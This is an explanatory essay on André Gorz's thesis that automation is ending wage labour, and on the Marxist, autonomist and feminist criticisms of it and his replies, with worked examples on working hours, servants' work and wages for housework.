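# Criticisms of André Gorz's end-of-work thesis and his replies

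## What Gorz meant by the end of work

André Gorz (1923–2007) was an Austrian-born French social philosopher and journalist. From 1980 onwards, he argued that automation was abolishing wage labour as the basis of society and that the working class could no longer lead society beyond capitalism. He was born Gerhard Hirsch in Vienna, spent the Second World War in Switzerland, where he studied chemical engineering, and was living in Paris by 1949 (Granter, Gilloch and colleagues, 2023, *Introduction* to a journal issue for his centenary).

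Readers often place Gorz among the theorists of the "end of work", a phrase that the American writer Jeremy Rifkin used as a book title in 1995. Fourel and Gollain (2014), in their portrait *André Gorz*, accept the label but warn that it leaves out the detail of his analysis and the changes in it. Gorz's own phrase in 1980 was "the abolition of work", and he used "work" in a narrow sense. The nine theses that open his best-known book, which a Spanish journal reprinted as *Temas para una izquierda futura* (2020), define work as an activity done for another party, for a wage, in forms and hours the payer sets, and for ends the worker has not chosen. By this definition, a hired farmhand works, but a miner who grows leeks behind his house does not.

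If work in this sense were abolished, people would still have plenty of effort to make and plenty of reasons to cooperate. Gorz wanted to gradually reduce, but never eliminate, the need to sell one's time to buy the right to live. He thought Paul Lafargue's nineteenth-century pamphlet *The Right to Be Lazy* had framed the demand for shorter hours too narrowly. People with more time would do many things for themselves that money cannot buy, and some that they now pay for.

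### The books

Gorz had not always held this view. In the 1960s he defended a strategy led by workers and their unions. Fourel and Gollain note that in *Le socialisme difficile* (1967) he still expected production to remain people's main activity and their main tie to society. He also saw the struggle for emancipation as resistance to an ever finer division of labour that stripped workers of their knowledge.

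The break came with *Farewell to the Working Class* (1982; French original 1980). In *Crisis and Utopia*, Granter and Aroles (2023) treat *Paths to Paradise* (1983) as its sequel and describe the change in these years as a move from reducing alienation in work to reducing working time. Gorz gave his fullest philosophical statement in *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989; French original 1988), where he asked which activities are suited to economic rationality, the aim of producing as much as possible for sale per hour of measured work. His late book *Reclaiming Work* (1997) is a critical examination of the wage-based society, in which a paid job is the main source of income, rights and social standing. By then he had given up part of the earlier books' conceptual scheme.

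### Four claims

Gorz's 1980s thesis consists of four claims that can be accepted or rejected separately. For example, a reader might accept that automation saves labour but deny that industrial workers have lost their political role.

1. Automation cuts the hours of paid work that an economy needs, and growth cannot restore full employment. The reasoning starts from arithmetic. Total hours equal output divided by output per hour, so hours fall whenever productivity grows faster than output. In the mid-1980s Gorz put productivity growth across the economy at 3 to 4 per cent a year and growth in commercial goods and services at about 2 per cent. On those figures an economy can expand every year and still need 1 to 2 per cent less labour.

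The French economist Lionel Stoléru had written that the savings would pay for new jobs elsewhere, even if only in leisure. Gorz replied with a dilemma. A service that saves its customers time, such as a fast-food chain, sells because it uses fewer paid hours than the unpaid hours it replaces, so it increases free time further. A service that saves no time overall sells only to people who earn much more than those who serve them. His argument about time-saving services is weaker than he needed, because four paid hours that replace ten unpaid ones still add four hours of employment. Gorz expected rationalisation to reduce those four hours too, so his claim is a forecast about rates of change and does not follow from the logic of saving time alone.

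2. Industrial workers can no longer take control of production, so the agent of change, if there is one, is the non-class of non-workers. By this name Gorz meant the unemployed and the casually or temporarily employed, who do not identify with a job or a class. In the nine theses he reasoned that skilled workers had drawn their power from their hold over production, and that automation was destroying it. Their unions would therefore defend jobs and skills, and would stay on the defensive. People with no trade to defend had a different interest, which Gorz described as "winning the power no longer to function as a worker".

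Granter and Aroles quote him as counting the majority of the population in this group. Yet he did not give it a historical mission like the one Marx gave the proletariat, or say that it could take power. He held only that a society of free time could not come about without it or against it, and he admitted that he did not know which political force would bring that society about. Many on the left nevertheless took the book to mean that the working class had disappeared, a reading that Granter and colleagues consider unfair.

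3. Complex production will always contain heteronomous work, so freedom lies mainly outside it. Heteronomous work is work in which a system of production beyond the worker's control sets the goals, methods and timing. Gorz used ball bearings to explain why it persists. The people in a bearing factory can share out their tasks, improve their conditions and have a say in the design of the machines. They cannot decide for themselves what a bearing is to be, because other factories need bearings that fit whatever their origin. A change of ownership leaves this dependence in place. Gorz pointed to a Soviet-style attempt to get round it, the "Nazarova method", which broke the Five-Year Plan down into norms for each work station. An operator in a chemical complex of thirty thousand people still performed one of thousands of operations, and had no experience of the common purpose that the plan described.

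Gorz thought that standardizing tasks made work impersonal but also made it possible to shorten working hours. One person can take over a standard task from another, so a society can share such tasks among more people. If 800 people work 40 hours a week, 1,000 people can do the same work in 32, but only if the newcomers can do the existing workers' jobs. Gorz believed that those who promised self-management would make work fulfilling for everyone were spreading a dangerous illusion.

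4. The saved time should go to everyone through shorter hours, or society will divide into job-holders and servants. Since Gorz took the decline of paid work to be under way already, he saw the political choice as one between two ways of managing it, a society of unemployment and a society of free time. In a paper for a trade-union symposium in 1986 he proposed to cut the working year in stages from about 1,600 hours to about 1,000 over fifteen years, with no loss of purchasing power. That requires incomes to follow the wealth that society produces instead of the hours each person puts in.

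Harris, Zamora Garcia and Ford (2023), in *André Gorz and contemporary Frankfurt School Critical Theory*, quote a passage from *Farewell* in which Gorz called shorter working hours necessary but insufficient, because free time might otherwise fill with the products of the entertainment industry and drive people back into private solitude. He was therefore interested in local workshops, community schools and mutual-aid groups, where people could put the time to use.

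### Which work is becoming scarce

Gorz wrote in the *Critique* that the work-based society was in crisis because "work in a very precise sense has become scarce", while much of what remained to be done fell outside that sense. He gave four tests for work in this economic sense, so being paid is not sufficient. The activity must create a use value, meaning that it is useful to someone apart from the price it fetches. The worker must also do it for exchange, in the public sphere, and in a measurable amount of time at the highest possible productivity.

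| | Creates use value | For exchange | In the public sphere | Measurable time, highest productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shoeshiner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent | Yes | No | No | No |

The factory worker is the standard case, because strangers buy the product at a public price and the employer can count how many units the worker makes in an hour.

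A doctor also sells a useful service in public, but the number of patients seen per day does not measure how well the doctor has treated them. Gorz thought the French practice of paying general practitioners by the treatment showed the harm in using such a measure. Paying this way requires standard treatments, which in turn require standard patients. The doctor sorts people into cases, replaces examination with laboratory tests and advice with prescriptions, and earns more by hurrying. Gorz extended the point to teachers and childminders, and in another form to firefighters, who do their job best when they have nothing to do.

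The shoeshiner's "no" is the most debatable entry in the table. The client gets clean shoes, and an economist would say that the payment proves their usefulness. Gorz's stricter standard was whether the work saves time for society as a whole. The shoeshiner's work does not, because the client could have polished the shoes himself in less time than he spent sitting in the chair. He pays for the pleasure of having someone serve him. Gorz called all such jobs servants' work, and much of the criticism of him concerns whether that category is coherent.

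Gorz's remarks on families make clear how parenting fares on the four tests, though he did not apply them to it himself. Feeding and washing a child is useful, but nobody buys it, it takes place in private, and a mother who charged a night nurse's rates for sitting up with a sick child would change the meaning of the act. He classed such tasks as work-for-oneself, his term for unpaid work, such as housework, that benefits the people who do it and their households. He knew that women did most of this work, and feminists have pressed him on the implications.

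Work-for-oneself still answers a need. Autonomous activity, which Gorz wanted to see fill most of people's lives, is what they choose freely and do for its own sake, not to sell or to meet a need. In his example of knitting, a craftworker who designs pullovers for the market has plenty of technical freedom but must look for a gap in the market and a profitable ratio of price to cost. Neighbours who set up a workshop to make pullovers for themselves and their friends do not count the hours, and spend many of them talking. The boundary between work-for-oneself and autonomous activity can move with the time available. Cooking a meal is a chore for someone in a hurry, but may be a pleasure for the same person on a free afternoon with company.

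These distinctions make the thesis more precise but harder to test. If new jobs appear mainly in care or servants' work, Gorz can say that work in the economic sense is still shrinking even as employment rises. The same argument cannot defend his 1980 statement that growth could not restore full employment, because that statement concerns jobs of any kind.

### The society he wanted and the division he feared

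Gorz's use of the word "dual" has caused much confusion. He proposed a dual society in which every person divides their time between a little heteronomous work and much autonomous activity. He feared a social division into two groups, in which some people hold the good jobs and the rest serve them. To use his figures for the working year, suppose ten people each work 1,600 hours, and the total work then falls from 16,000 hours to 10,000. All ten can go on working at 1,000 hours each, or six can keep their full-time jobs, with 400 hours left over, while the other four look for something to sell to them.

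Gorz thought Western Europe was drifting towards the second outcome. He cited a projection by Wolfgang Lecher, of the German trade-union federation's research institute, in which a quarter of the active population would be skilled workers in permanent jobs, a quarter would have insecure, badly paid jobs, and half would be unemployed, semi-unemployed or doing odd jobs.

Gorz's terms are easy to confuse. *Farewell* has a chapter in favour of a dual society, but three years later, in *Paths to Paradise*, Gorz warned of "a dualistic division of the active population" (reproduced in For Work / Against Work's *Gorz Citations*). Harris and colleagues call his proposal a "dual economy", although Gorz had said in his 1986 paper that autonomous activities should not count as one sector of such an economy.

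Gorz wrote that in Greek thought, slaves and women did the necessary work so that some men could be free. In his reading, Marx imagined machines replacing the slaves, so that everyone could work a little and spend the rest of their time on activities that were ends in themselves. Gorz's dual society follows Marx's arrangement, while the division into job-holders and servants would bring back something close to the Greek one.

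This also explains why Gorz did not simply propose that the employed should support the rest. He valued a paid job in the public sphere for the standing it gives. A housewife who takes a job in a school canteen may do much the same tasks as before, but she now has a contract, a recognised place among other citizens, and a time of day when her obligations end. He wanted everyone to have a small amount of such work, so in the 1980s he tied a guaranteed income to a quota of work that people could spread over a lifetime, a condition he later reconsidered.

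## Marxist objections: the working class and freedom within work

Gorz's Marxist critics mostly agreed with him that the old industries were shedding workers, and some wanted shorter hours as much as he did, but they disagreed with him about politics. They argued that people who live by selling their labour are still the majority and still the only ones who can halt production, so a left that gives up on them has nobody to carry out its programme.

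### Whether the working class shrank or changed

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel made this case in most detail. He was a leading Trotskyist, a revolutionary Marxist who opposed the Soviet bureaucracy. In *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour*, Mandel (1985) defined the working class as everyone who has to sell their labour power to live. That includes office staff, farm labourers and the unemployed, and leaves out only those managers and officials who could live off their capital. By this definition the world had about a billion wage earners, more than ever before. For Mandel, membership also didn't depend on how people see themselves, so a worker who feels no tie to any class still belongs to the working class.

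Shannon (1997) argued in *As tasty as three-day-old bread*, a review of a later Gorz book for the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left, that the working class had changed in makeup but had not disappeared. People in part-time service jobs are harder to organise than factory workers, but Shannon did not think this made organising them impossible. *Social theorist André Gorz dies, aged 84*, a 2007 obituary on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, accused Gorz of basing his conclusion on a superficial reading of the fall in industrial employment in the West.

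Much of this dispute is about definitions. Mandel counts a cleaner on a temporary contract as a proletarian, because the cleaner has to sell labour to live. Gorz would probably place the same cleaner in the non-class of non-workers, because the cleaner does not identify with the job or with a class. Mandel's figure of a billion therefore does not refute Gorz, who knew that most of these people worked for wages. Granter and colleagues have a point when they complain that the left misread him as announcing the end of the working class. Shannon, for instance, writes that Gorz declared it "as extinct as the dinosaurs". But Gorz invited the misreading when he titled his book *Farewell to the Working Class* and called people with temporary jobs "non-workers".

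The main disagreement is over whether living by a wage leads people to act together. Mandel thought it gave them the potential to do so, though he admitted that the political consciousness of wage earners and the quality of their leaders were "absolutely inadequate". He also feared that prolonged unemployment was fragmenting the working class.

Gorz replied in the *Critique* that employers had built the fragmentation into the way they hired. He took this explanation from Lecher, the German union researcher. A firm keeps a stable core of employees, who accept retraining and changes of post in return for security. It teaches them skills useful mainly to itself, so each side depends on the other. Around this core it keeps a second workforce that it can expand or cut as orders rise and fall, so the core's security depends on the insecurity of other wage earners. Gorz noted that large Japanese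 companies could promise jobs for life to about a quarter of the country's employees because their subcontractors absorbed the layoffs.

This is good evidence that a common class position does not produce solidarity by itself. It is weaker evidence that class has stopped mattering, because Lecher described the conflict between core and peripheral workers as adding to a continuing conflict between labour and capital. Mandel also proposed a remedy close to Gorz's. He called for an immediate 35-hour week with no loss of weekly pay and compulsory hiring, so that employed and unemployed workers would have a common interest again.

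### Who could bring the change about

Shannon asked how people without economic power could end the rule of those who have it. Employers depend on workers turning up. If train drivers stay at home, goods stop moving, but an unemployed person who refuses to work costs an employer nothing. Mandel added that wage workers acquire the habits of mass organisation, solidarity and cooperation through their place in production, and he thought a century of experience had shown no other group with the same capacity. Peasants in poor countries had often helped bring down a regime but had not gone on to build socialism.

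*Proletariat adieu* (1981), published in the German Marxist journal MSZ, recalled Gorz's earlier statement that if no revolutionary class existed, he could only keep silent.

Gorz conceded much of the objection. The World Socialist Web Site quotes an interview in which he called the "post-industrial neo-proletariat" obviously incapable of seizing power, and said the same of the traditional working class. He added that no strategy for taking power could overcome the repressive means of a modern state. His critics said the non-class could not seize power, and he did not ask it to. But his programme, a shorter working year with no loss of income, would still need someone strong enough to impose it on employers and governments.

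In practice Gorz looked to the unions, although *Farewell* seems to rule them out. He wrote there that anyone who rejects work must also give up the labour movement's strategy and its ways of organising. Edmond Maire, the leader of the French union confederation CFDT, objected in 1980 that this left workers with no way to act on their own work, and perhaps not even the wish to. Maire was defending the CFDT's programme of workers' self-management, and his objection did not depend on Marxist doctrine.

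In *Andre Gorz erwidert Edmond Maire*, a Libération interview translated by a German journal, Gorz answered that he had always considered workers' control an absolutely necessary goal, even in the largest companies. By this he meant a say over conditions and the organisation of tasks. He denied only that it amounted to taking over the means of production. He preferred workers to win control over one matter after another from management rather than accept a managing role that would restrict what they could do. He also praised the CFDT's slogan about working less so that everyone could have work and live better. If the labour movement wanted to keep its influence, he said, it had to organise people outside the workplace too. Maire had warned that people who found their fulfilment elsewhere would become the planners' playthings at work. Gorz thought experience had shown the opposite, because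 people with a life and skills of their own are less willing to put up with factory discipline.

Eight years later, in the *Critique*, Gorz wrote that the future of work and of the unions depended on how far the unions could influence technological change. He saw a danger that German unions, which drew their strength from skilled workers, might end up defending a privileged group against everyone else. The danger for Italian unions was that they were strong among semi-skilled workers, whose numbers were falling, but weak among the growing numbers of new technicians and casual workers. Both had to create what the German Social Democrat Peter Glotz called "solidarity between the strong and the weak", and Gorz thought the way to do it was a planned reduction of working hours without loss of income.

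Gorz thus gave the unions a role in sharing out paid work, which *Farewell* (1980) had not offered them, but he still denied them the role of leading the working class to control of production. His reply to Maire shows that he already held much of this view in 1980, so his sentence about rejecting the movement's forms overstated his position. Giving the unions this role was still a large concession to Mandel and Shannon, because it meant that people without bargaining power would get their share of work and free time only if people who had it bargained on their behalf.

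Gorz told Libération that sharing jobs out presupposes that nobody is irreplaceable. But skilled workers can bargain hard because employers cannot easily replace them, so Gorz was asking them to use their bargaining power to remove one of its sources.

Events in Germany partly support both sides. A seven-week strike in 1984 put the metalworkers' union IG Metall on the way to a 35-hour week. Organised workers in a core industry won it, as Mandel would have predicted. According to the World Socialist Web Site, however, later agreements traded the shorter week for flexible shifts without a matching rise in income, and by 2004 the union was prepared to return to 40 hours at companies such as Siemens. The obituary blames arguments that the union took from Gorz, but it also describes how global competition weakened unions everywhere, which would explain the retreat even without Gorz's influence.

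Insecure workers have proved more able to organise than either side expected. ZNetwork's *André Gorz Was the Theorist Who Predicted the Revolt* credits *Farewell* with anticipating today's bogus self-employment, in which people without rights or benefits work to a company's deadlines. Some of these workers, including delivery riders, have since formed or joined unions. This counts against the idea that casual workers cannot organise, but it gives little support to Gorz's idea of a non-class. The riders organised as workers, around pay and conditions, whereas he had expected such people to want to stop being workers altogether.

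### Whether work in a large plant can be free

Marxists were more troubled by Gorz's acceptance of heteronomous work as permanent than by his doubts about the proletariat. They argued that if hierarchy and monotony come from production for profit, a society that abolishes profit can abolish them too, and that anyone who tells workers to look for freedom after hours has given up too early. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Gorz's early work treated alienation as an evil that the overthrow of capitalism would end, but from the 1970s he treated it as a feature of any complex society.

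The philosopher Jan Kandiyali attributes to Marx the view that people become free through necessary labour, because by doing it they help others to meet their needs. On this reading, shorter hours alone could not make anyone free, since freedom requires taking part in the work that society cannot do without.

One of Gorz's two arguments for the permanence of heteronomous work concerned machinery. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx described a system of machines in which the science that drives the process does not exist in the worker's mind and acts on the worker as an alien power. He added that this holds only while the machines are capital and the worker a wage-worker. Gorz called that "a superfluous addition", because nothing in the description depended on who owned the plant. He could not see how people in a refinery could regard it as their own tool, or how its products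 could relate directly to their needs.

Gorz's other argument concerned knowledge. Even a bicycle requires people who know how to draw wire, cast tubes in special alloys, cut cogs and make paint, and others who know how to build the machines for each job. No individual, or even a group of thousands, can master all of this, so separate plants have to coordinate through procedures set in advance. Gorz distinguished this division of labour between plants from the splitting of tasks within one plant. A firm can reverse the latter by letting teams organise their own work, and he granted that such work might be fascinating. But as with the ball bearings, the team still could not decide what its product was for.

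The argument from machinery is weaker than the argument from knowledge. Whether refinery workers receive a wage depends on who owns the refinery and how the proceeds are shared, and a cooperative could own it. The argument from knowledge still holds if the owner changes. *Travail, liberté et nécessité dans l'utopie communiste* draws a similar lesson from Gorz, that every human collective has a density that no reform will remove.

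Mandel answered that the technology itself could have been different. Firms chose the internal combustion engine and detergents over the alternatives because they were profitable. American employers introduced numerically controlled machine tools after the strike wave of 1946. By Mandel's account, fear of these machines broke union power in the plants that built machine tools, although forty years later the machines made up less than 1 per cent of the machine tools in American industry.

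Gorz agreed with more of this than his critics acknowledged. Following the economist Stephen Marglin, he held that employers had originally subdivided labour to dominate workers. He also told Libération that workers could determine the aims of production if society redesigned its technologies. By 1988 he was more pessimistic, and wrote that worldwide specialisation had made the loss of craft skills largely irreversible.

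He also argued on political grounds that some activities need a central plan, and that the people who carry it out can choose only how to do so. If a country extends self-management to everything, as Yugoslavia tried to do, no plan is binding and the market decides. Mandel proposed that people settle the plan together as citizens, under several competing parties, with a working day short enough to give them time to learn and to govern. Gorz's bicycle example doesn't refute this proposal, because it shows only that a team in a chain factory cannot set the purpose of its work, not that a whole society cannot.

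Part of the difficulty is that "alienation" covers two different conditions. A refinery operator may work under a manager who sets the pace and can dismiss people, and must also keep the process at the temperature that makes usable fuel. Common ownership could remove the manager's powers, but not the need to maintain that temperature. Harris and colleagues defend Gorz with the same distinction. They grant that competition and the drive for efficiency cause many of the worker's troubles, but argue that some alienation is permanent because production must meet social needs whatever any one worker wants. This permanent alienation is real, but much milder than what Marx described in the factories of his time.

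Whether a job in a bicycle industry can be free depends on what freedom requires. Gorz measured work against "the total self-realization of individuals", and no such job will meet that standard. On Kandiyali's reading, Marx asks only that people knowingly meet one another's needs, which a chain-maker could do without choosing the chain's design. Gorz valued this side of work too. Novara Media's *6 Things André Gorz Can Teach Us About Building a Post-Work Society* (2017) summarizes his view that professional work in the service of anonymous others connects people to society at large. But he did not think this connection made the work itself free.

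The *Critique* also contains evidence for the Marxist side. Gorz described American firms that had let workers organise themselves and share in the results. In some cases productivity rose by 20 per cent a year for several years. Sales could not keep up, so management eventually cut jobs, and the workers concluded that cooperation had been a swindle. The failure came from management's power to decide who would lose out when less labour was needed, not from the machinery. A firm that belonged to its workers could have cut everyone's hours instead.

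Gorz later moved some way towards his critics. In 1988 he had expected standardised industrial labour to persist even if the labour market disappeared. In *Reclaiming Work: Beyond the Wage-Based Society* (1999), the English edition of his 1997 book, he wanted to free work from the constraints of "hours, hierarchy, productivity", which he said reflected its subordination to capital.

The World Socialist Movement raised a different objection in *What About the Workers?* The group, which is unrelated to the Trotskyist website of similar name, wants a society without money in which all work is voluntary. It found it hard to imagine compelling people to work if they had free access to whatever they needed. This does not answer Gorz's point about coordination, since volunteers making bicycles would still have to make chains that fit. But it does apply to his proposal to make a guaranteed income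 conditional on a quota of work, because the quota is a form of compulsion that coordinating production does not require.

### The autonomist attack

The American journal Midnight Notes attacked Gorz on different grounds. Its writers were autonomists, Marxists who explain changes in capitalism mainly as responses to workers' resistance and who count unpaid people such as housewives and students as part of the working class. Unlike Mandel, they did not want everyone to be employed. They endorsed, at least as a minimum programme, the idea that the ruling class should post people their pay and let them stay at home.

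Midnight Notes began its review of *Farewell* (about 1984, reposted on the website libcom in 2019) with Gorz's definition of work. Gorz had written that a wage entitles workers to as much social labour as they have sold. In Marxist theory this is false, because employers profit by getting more hours of labour out of workers than their wages can buy back. Midnight Notes concluded that Gorz's definition ruled out exploitation, and that this was why he could dismiss the fight for higher wages as mere consumerism.

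Their reading is fair to the sentence but not to his work as a whole. In the *Critique*, Gorz explains industry by the separation of workers from the means of production, which allowed owners to make workers produce more than they needed and to use the surplus to expand. He also describes with evident sympathy the wildcat strikes, absenteeism and sabotage of semi-skilled workers around 1970, and their demand for equal and maximum pay. His source was a French book presenting the ideas of Mario Tronti and Antonio Negri, two founders of Italian autonomism. He also referred readers to his chapter on the non-class. Gorz and Midnight Notes had both taken the refusal of work partly from Italian autonomism.

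The reviewers made a stronger case about unpaid work. Gorz wanted people with more free time to grow food, repair things and run laundries and canteens with their neighbours. Midnight Notes saw this as a way of lowering the cost of keeping workers alive and fit to work. Suppose a household needs goods and services worth 500 francs a week and begins to provide 100 francs' worth itself. An employer can now pay it 400 without lowering its standard of living. The employer keeps the other 100 francs, and the household gains no free time if its unpaid work takes as long as the paid hours it gave up. A government can likewise save money by closing a public service and leaving neighbours to replace it. Mandel, who shared few of the reviewers' other views, also warned that spreading unpaid work during mass unemployment would help employers to raise profits.

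Gorz's defence is that he never proposed unpaid work without the income. In the *Critique* he asks for shorter hours "without loss of income", and if households keep their 500 francs, the things they make for themselves add to what they have. This defence holds for the complete programme, but a government or an employer may adopt the self-help and leave out the income, and only organised pressure over wages and benefits could prevent that. Midnight Notes therefore had good reason to insist that workers should not give up the wage struggle while others still controlled the means of producing wealth. The reviewers thought Gorz's plans for the household had the same fault, since he opposed wages for housework and wanted to extend the way people work at home to more of life.

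## Servants, housework and the feminist objections

Midnight Notes feared that Gorz's programme would leave people with more unpaid work at home, but Gorz was more worried about paid housework. In the late 1980s French politicians, employers' economists and the CFDT hoped to replace lost industrial jobs with jobs in cleaning, cooking and home delivery. Gorz thought this would bring back a class of servants. This is one of his clearest arguments, but it leaves open who does the housework when nobody is paid for it.

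### When it pays to hire a cleaner

Suppose a flat takes two hours to clean, whoever does it. A client who hires a cleaner saves two hours, but the cleaner spends two, so society saves no time. The client must also earn the cleaner's pay. If both earn the same hourly wage, that takes him two hours, and he might as well have cleaned the flat himself. He gains free time only if he earns more per hour than the cleaner. Gorz compared equal earners who hire each other to two mothers who pay one another to look after each other's children. He concluded that personal services could develop only "in a context of growing social inequality".

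The figures below test that conclusion. They exclude taxes, and in each case the client would need two hours to do the job himself.

| | Client's hourly pay | Cleaner's hourly pay | Cleaner's time | Client works to pay for it | Free time client gains | Time society saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, equal speed | 50 francs | 50 francs | 2 hours | 2 hours | None | None |
| Unequal pay, equal speed | 100 francs | 50 francs | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
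| Equal pay, faster cleaner | 50 francs | 50 francs | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

When client and cleaner work equally fast but earn different amounts, hiring depends on the pay gap. Even if that gap stays at two to one, the number of cleaners can rise because more high earners decide to hire, or because partners who used to do the cleaning take paid jobs. Gorz's argument is stronger in the long run, because once everyone who gains from the existing gap has hired a cleaner, further growth needs a wider gap or a subsidy. At the end of 1991 France introduced such a subsidy, which let households take half the cost of home help off their tax bill, up to a ceiling. If client and cleaner had equal pay and worked equally fast, this would cut the client's cost from 100 francs to 50, and he would gain an hour at the taxpayers' expense.

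Gorz also counted only hours, although people dislike some hours more than others. Someone who enjoys her job and hates ironing may gladly work two extra hours to avoid two hours of ironing, even if the person who irons for her earns the same hourly wage.

A cleaner who works faster than her client is a bigger problem for the argument, because both can earn the same and society still saves time. Gorz accepted this for plumbers and hairdressers, who do what their clients could not do as well or as quickly. He also included cleaning services that combine professional skill with equipment a household could not afford. Whether a particular cleaner does servants' work therefore depends on how fast she is, and Gorz gave no measurements.

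Granter and Aroles see Gorz's couriers bringing hot meals as forerunners of the riders who now work for Deliveroo and DoorDash. But a rider who takes six meals to six homes in one trip replaces six separate journeys, and so can save society time even if the rider is badly paid and insecure.

The American philosopher and activist Angela Davis, in *Women, Race & Class* (1981), wanted housework to follow the case of the faster cleaner, with trained, well-paid teams taking advanced machinery from home to home. Gorz knew of similar schemes. He objected to them mainly because he thought people who do nothing to look after a place stop being at home in it, rather than because of inequality. He thought a chauffeur-driven car similarly comes to belong more to the chauffeur than to its owner.

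His evidence came from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, which had set up communal kitchens, laundries and children's houses to free labour for production. As they grew richer, families took back some of the chores, and parents insisted on keeping their children with them at night. This is good evidence that people with time to spare want to look after their own children and belongings, but not that they want to clean their own baths.

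### Skill, care and the status of service workers

An economist might defend servants' work by pointing to what clients do with the time it saves them. If a surgeon operates for two more hours because someone else cleans her house, patients benefit. Gorz granted that such work could make indirect economic sense, but never entirely. Clients also use servants for private comfort, and the servants lose the chance to learn something more skilled. He mocked the idea that people who had croissants delivered were creative and irreplaceable every minute of their working day. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the division of roles is natural, but it helps less in the short run, because training enough surgeons for each to work less takes many years.

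Gorz's definition leaves out clients who cannot do the task themselves, such as disabled people who need a home help. Public funding also removes the link he draws between services and inequality, because a town can pay its home helps a decent wage out of taxes, and their clients need not be richer than they are.

Without public money, however, the economics of care are much the same as those of cleaning. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni (2024), in *Ideology at Work?*, explains the low pay of care workers with an argument from the economist William Baumol. A factory can raise wages without raising prices if its workers produce more per hour, but a childminder cannot watch many more children at once without looking after them less well. As industry becomes more productive, care therefore becomes more expensive relative to goods, and firms that sell care try to hold wages down.

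Baumol's reasoning supports Gorz, although Battistoni was not discussing him. If a carer's pay rises as fast as the client's, an hour of one-to-one care still costs an hour's pay, however rich the country gets. Most people can then buy a lot of care only if the carer earns less than they do, looks after several people at once, or gets part of her pay from the state.

The World Socialist Movement, reviewing the *Critique* in 1990, doubted that people who moved into services usually moved down the social scale. It pointed to Britain's 150,000 accountants, who were hardly worse off than factory workers. Gorz could answer that accountants are not servants by his definition, since most clients could not do the work as quickly. But the doubt still applies to his claim, made in a note without a source, that most jobs created in the United States over the previous twelve years or so were underpaid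 servants' jobs.

The reviewer also saw little evidence that the new servants had reached 14 per cent of the workforce, the share that domestic and personal servants made up in Victorian Britain. Gorz, who took that figure from the censuses of 1851 to 1911, thought the new servants were harder to see because most worked for service companies.

Three years later, in *Capitalisme, socialisme, écologie*, Gorz (1991) made the more modest claim that many of the new service jobs were part-time or insecure and needed few skills, and that women held a large share of them. He had already argued in the *Critique* that women who wished to be rid of their housework would unload it on a new group of underpaid people, who would do other families' chores as well as their own.

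### Whose work is work-for-oneself?

Gorz took his figures on unpaid housework from the Finnish feminist Hilkka Pietilä, with whom he disagreed. She cited a 1980 survey in which the average Finnish family did 7.2 hours of unpaid work a day. Women did more than five hours a day, men less than two, daughters 1.2 and sons 0.7. These four figures add up to more than 7.2, so they cannot all be shares of the same total. Pietilä valued the work at 42 per cent of Finland's gross national product, based on the wages local authorities paid home helps. She thought its value would be much higher if the same goods and services were priced at market rates.

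Gorz asked where such accounting would end. A grandmother could charge the confectioner's price for a birthday cake, and he could claim a wage for brushing his teeth, since it saved the health service money. These examples are effective against the idea that everything useful deserves payment. They do not weaken Pietilä's finding that women did more than twice as much of the work as men, because hours can be counted without pricing them.

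The tooth-brushing example shows a weakness in Gorz's category of work-for-oneself, meaning work that is meant to benefit only those who do it. Unlike a man brushing his teeth, a woman ironing her husband's shirts is working for someone else. Much of what Finnish women did therefore fell outside the category, unless the household counted as a single person.

For most of his discussion, Gorz counted housework as work for oneself. He then admitted that he had left out "the division of tasks and the relations of domination" within the home. He now wrote that women did more "work for them" than work for themselves, and that a wife who owed her husband obedience was the servant of a household he headed. This was a large concession, because he had described housework as the way people take possession of their own lives, and he now accepted that this was not yet true for most women.

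Writers also disagree about what unpaid work at home consists of. Gorz thought industry had taken over the making of food, cloth and other goods, leaving households with chores that were of no use to anyone else. Molyneux, in *Beyond the Domestic Labour Debate*, reports the French feminist Christine Delphy's contrasting view that women's labour in the family had always been essential to the economy. In the 1970s France still had more than a million women classified as "family aides", unpaid workers mostly in farming. Their families sold what they helped to produce, so their work does not fit Gorz's description of chores useful only to the household.

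### Wages for housework

Many feminists of the 1970s concluded that someone should pay for this work. The best-known group was the Wages for Housework campaign, whose leading writers included Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Selma James and Silvia Federici. As Battistoni explains, they argued that an employer who paid a man got the work of two people, because his wife fed him, looked after him and raised the next generation of workers.

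Gorz had opposed wages for housework since *Farewell*. Midnight Notes quote him as writing there that freeing women from housework should no longer be the main aim of the women's movement. He also wrote that even an opulent society could not afford to pay for housework at the going hourly rate. The reviewers replied that a demand capitalism could not meet was revolutionary.

Pietilä's estimate puts the wage bill for housework at 42 per cent of national product, or 160 per cent of the Finnish state's budget. But people already do the work, so paying them would not use up any more labour or materials. It would move income from some people to others, so it depends more on political strength than on what society can afford.

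In the *Critique*, Gorz relied on a better objection, that a wage for housework would confine women to the home. If housework became a woman's paid occupation, men would have a reason not to share it and would have to go on working full time. With jobs scarce, society would in effect pay women to stay out of the labour market, and they would risk losing the standing as citizens that a public job had given them. He thought they could escape this only by forming a permanent political force of their own. A housewife's wage would also not give her the fixed hours of a job outside the home.

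His main target was the social critic Ivan Illich, who thought women were better off when the sexes had separate spheres of work. Gorz attributed the same view to the German sociologist Claudia von Werlhof and called it the "generally hidden" meaning of the demand for a housework wage. That is unfair to Federici, who wanted the opposite and called her essay "Wages Against Housework". On Battistoni's account, the campaign demanded a wage so that women could see housework as work and refuse it.

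Still, a wage for housework could push women towards the home, as Gorz feared, even if its supporters do not want that. Suppose a husband earns 10,000 francs a month and his wife 7,000, and the state offers 5,000 to whichever of them stays at home. The couple lose 2,000 francs if she gives up her job and 5,000 if he does. The wage would have this effect as long as women earn less than men, unless the state also paid people with jobs for their housework.

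Gorz's claim that public work makes women citizens also needs qualifying. Davis, whom Battistoni discusses, pointed out that Black and working-class women in the United States had always worked outside their own homes, often as domestic servants. The law long denied domestic workers the protection that other workers had. For these women, a job was often in someone else's home, where a wage did not bring the public standing Gorz expected. His own view that servants remain personally dependent on the people they serve explains why.

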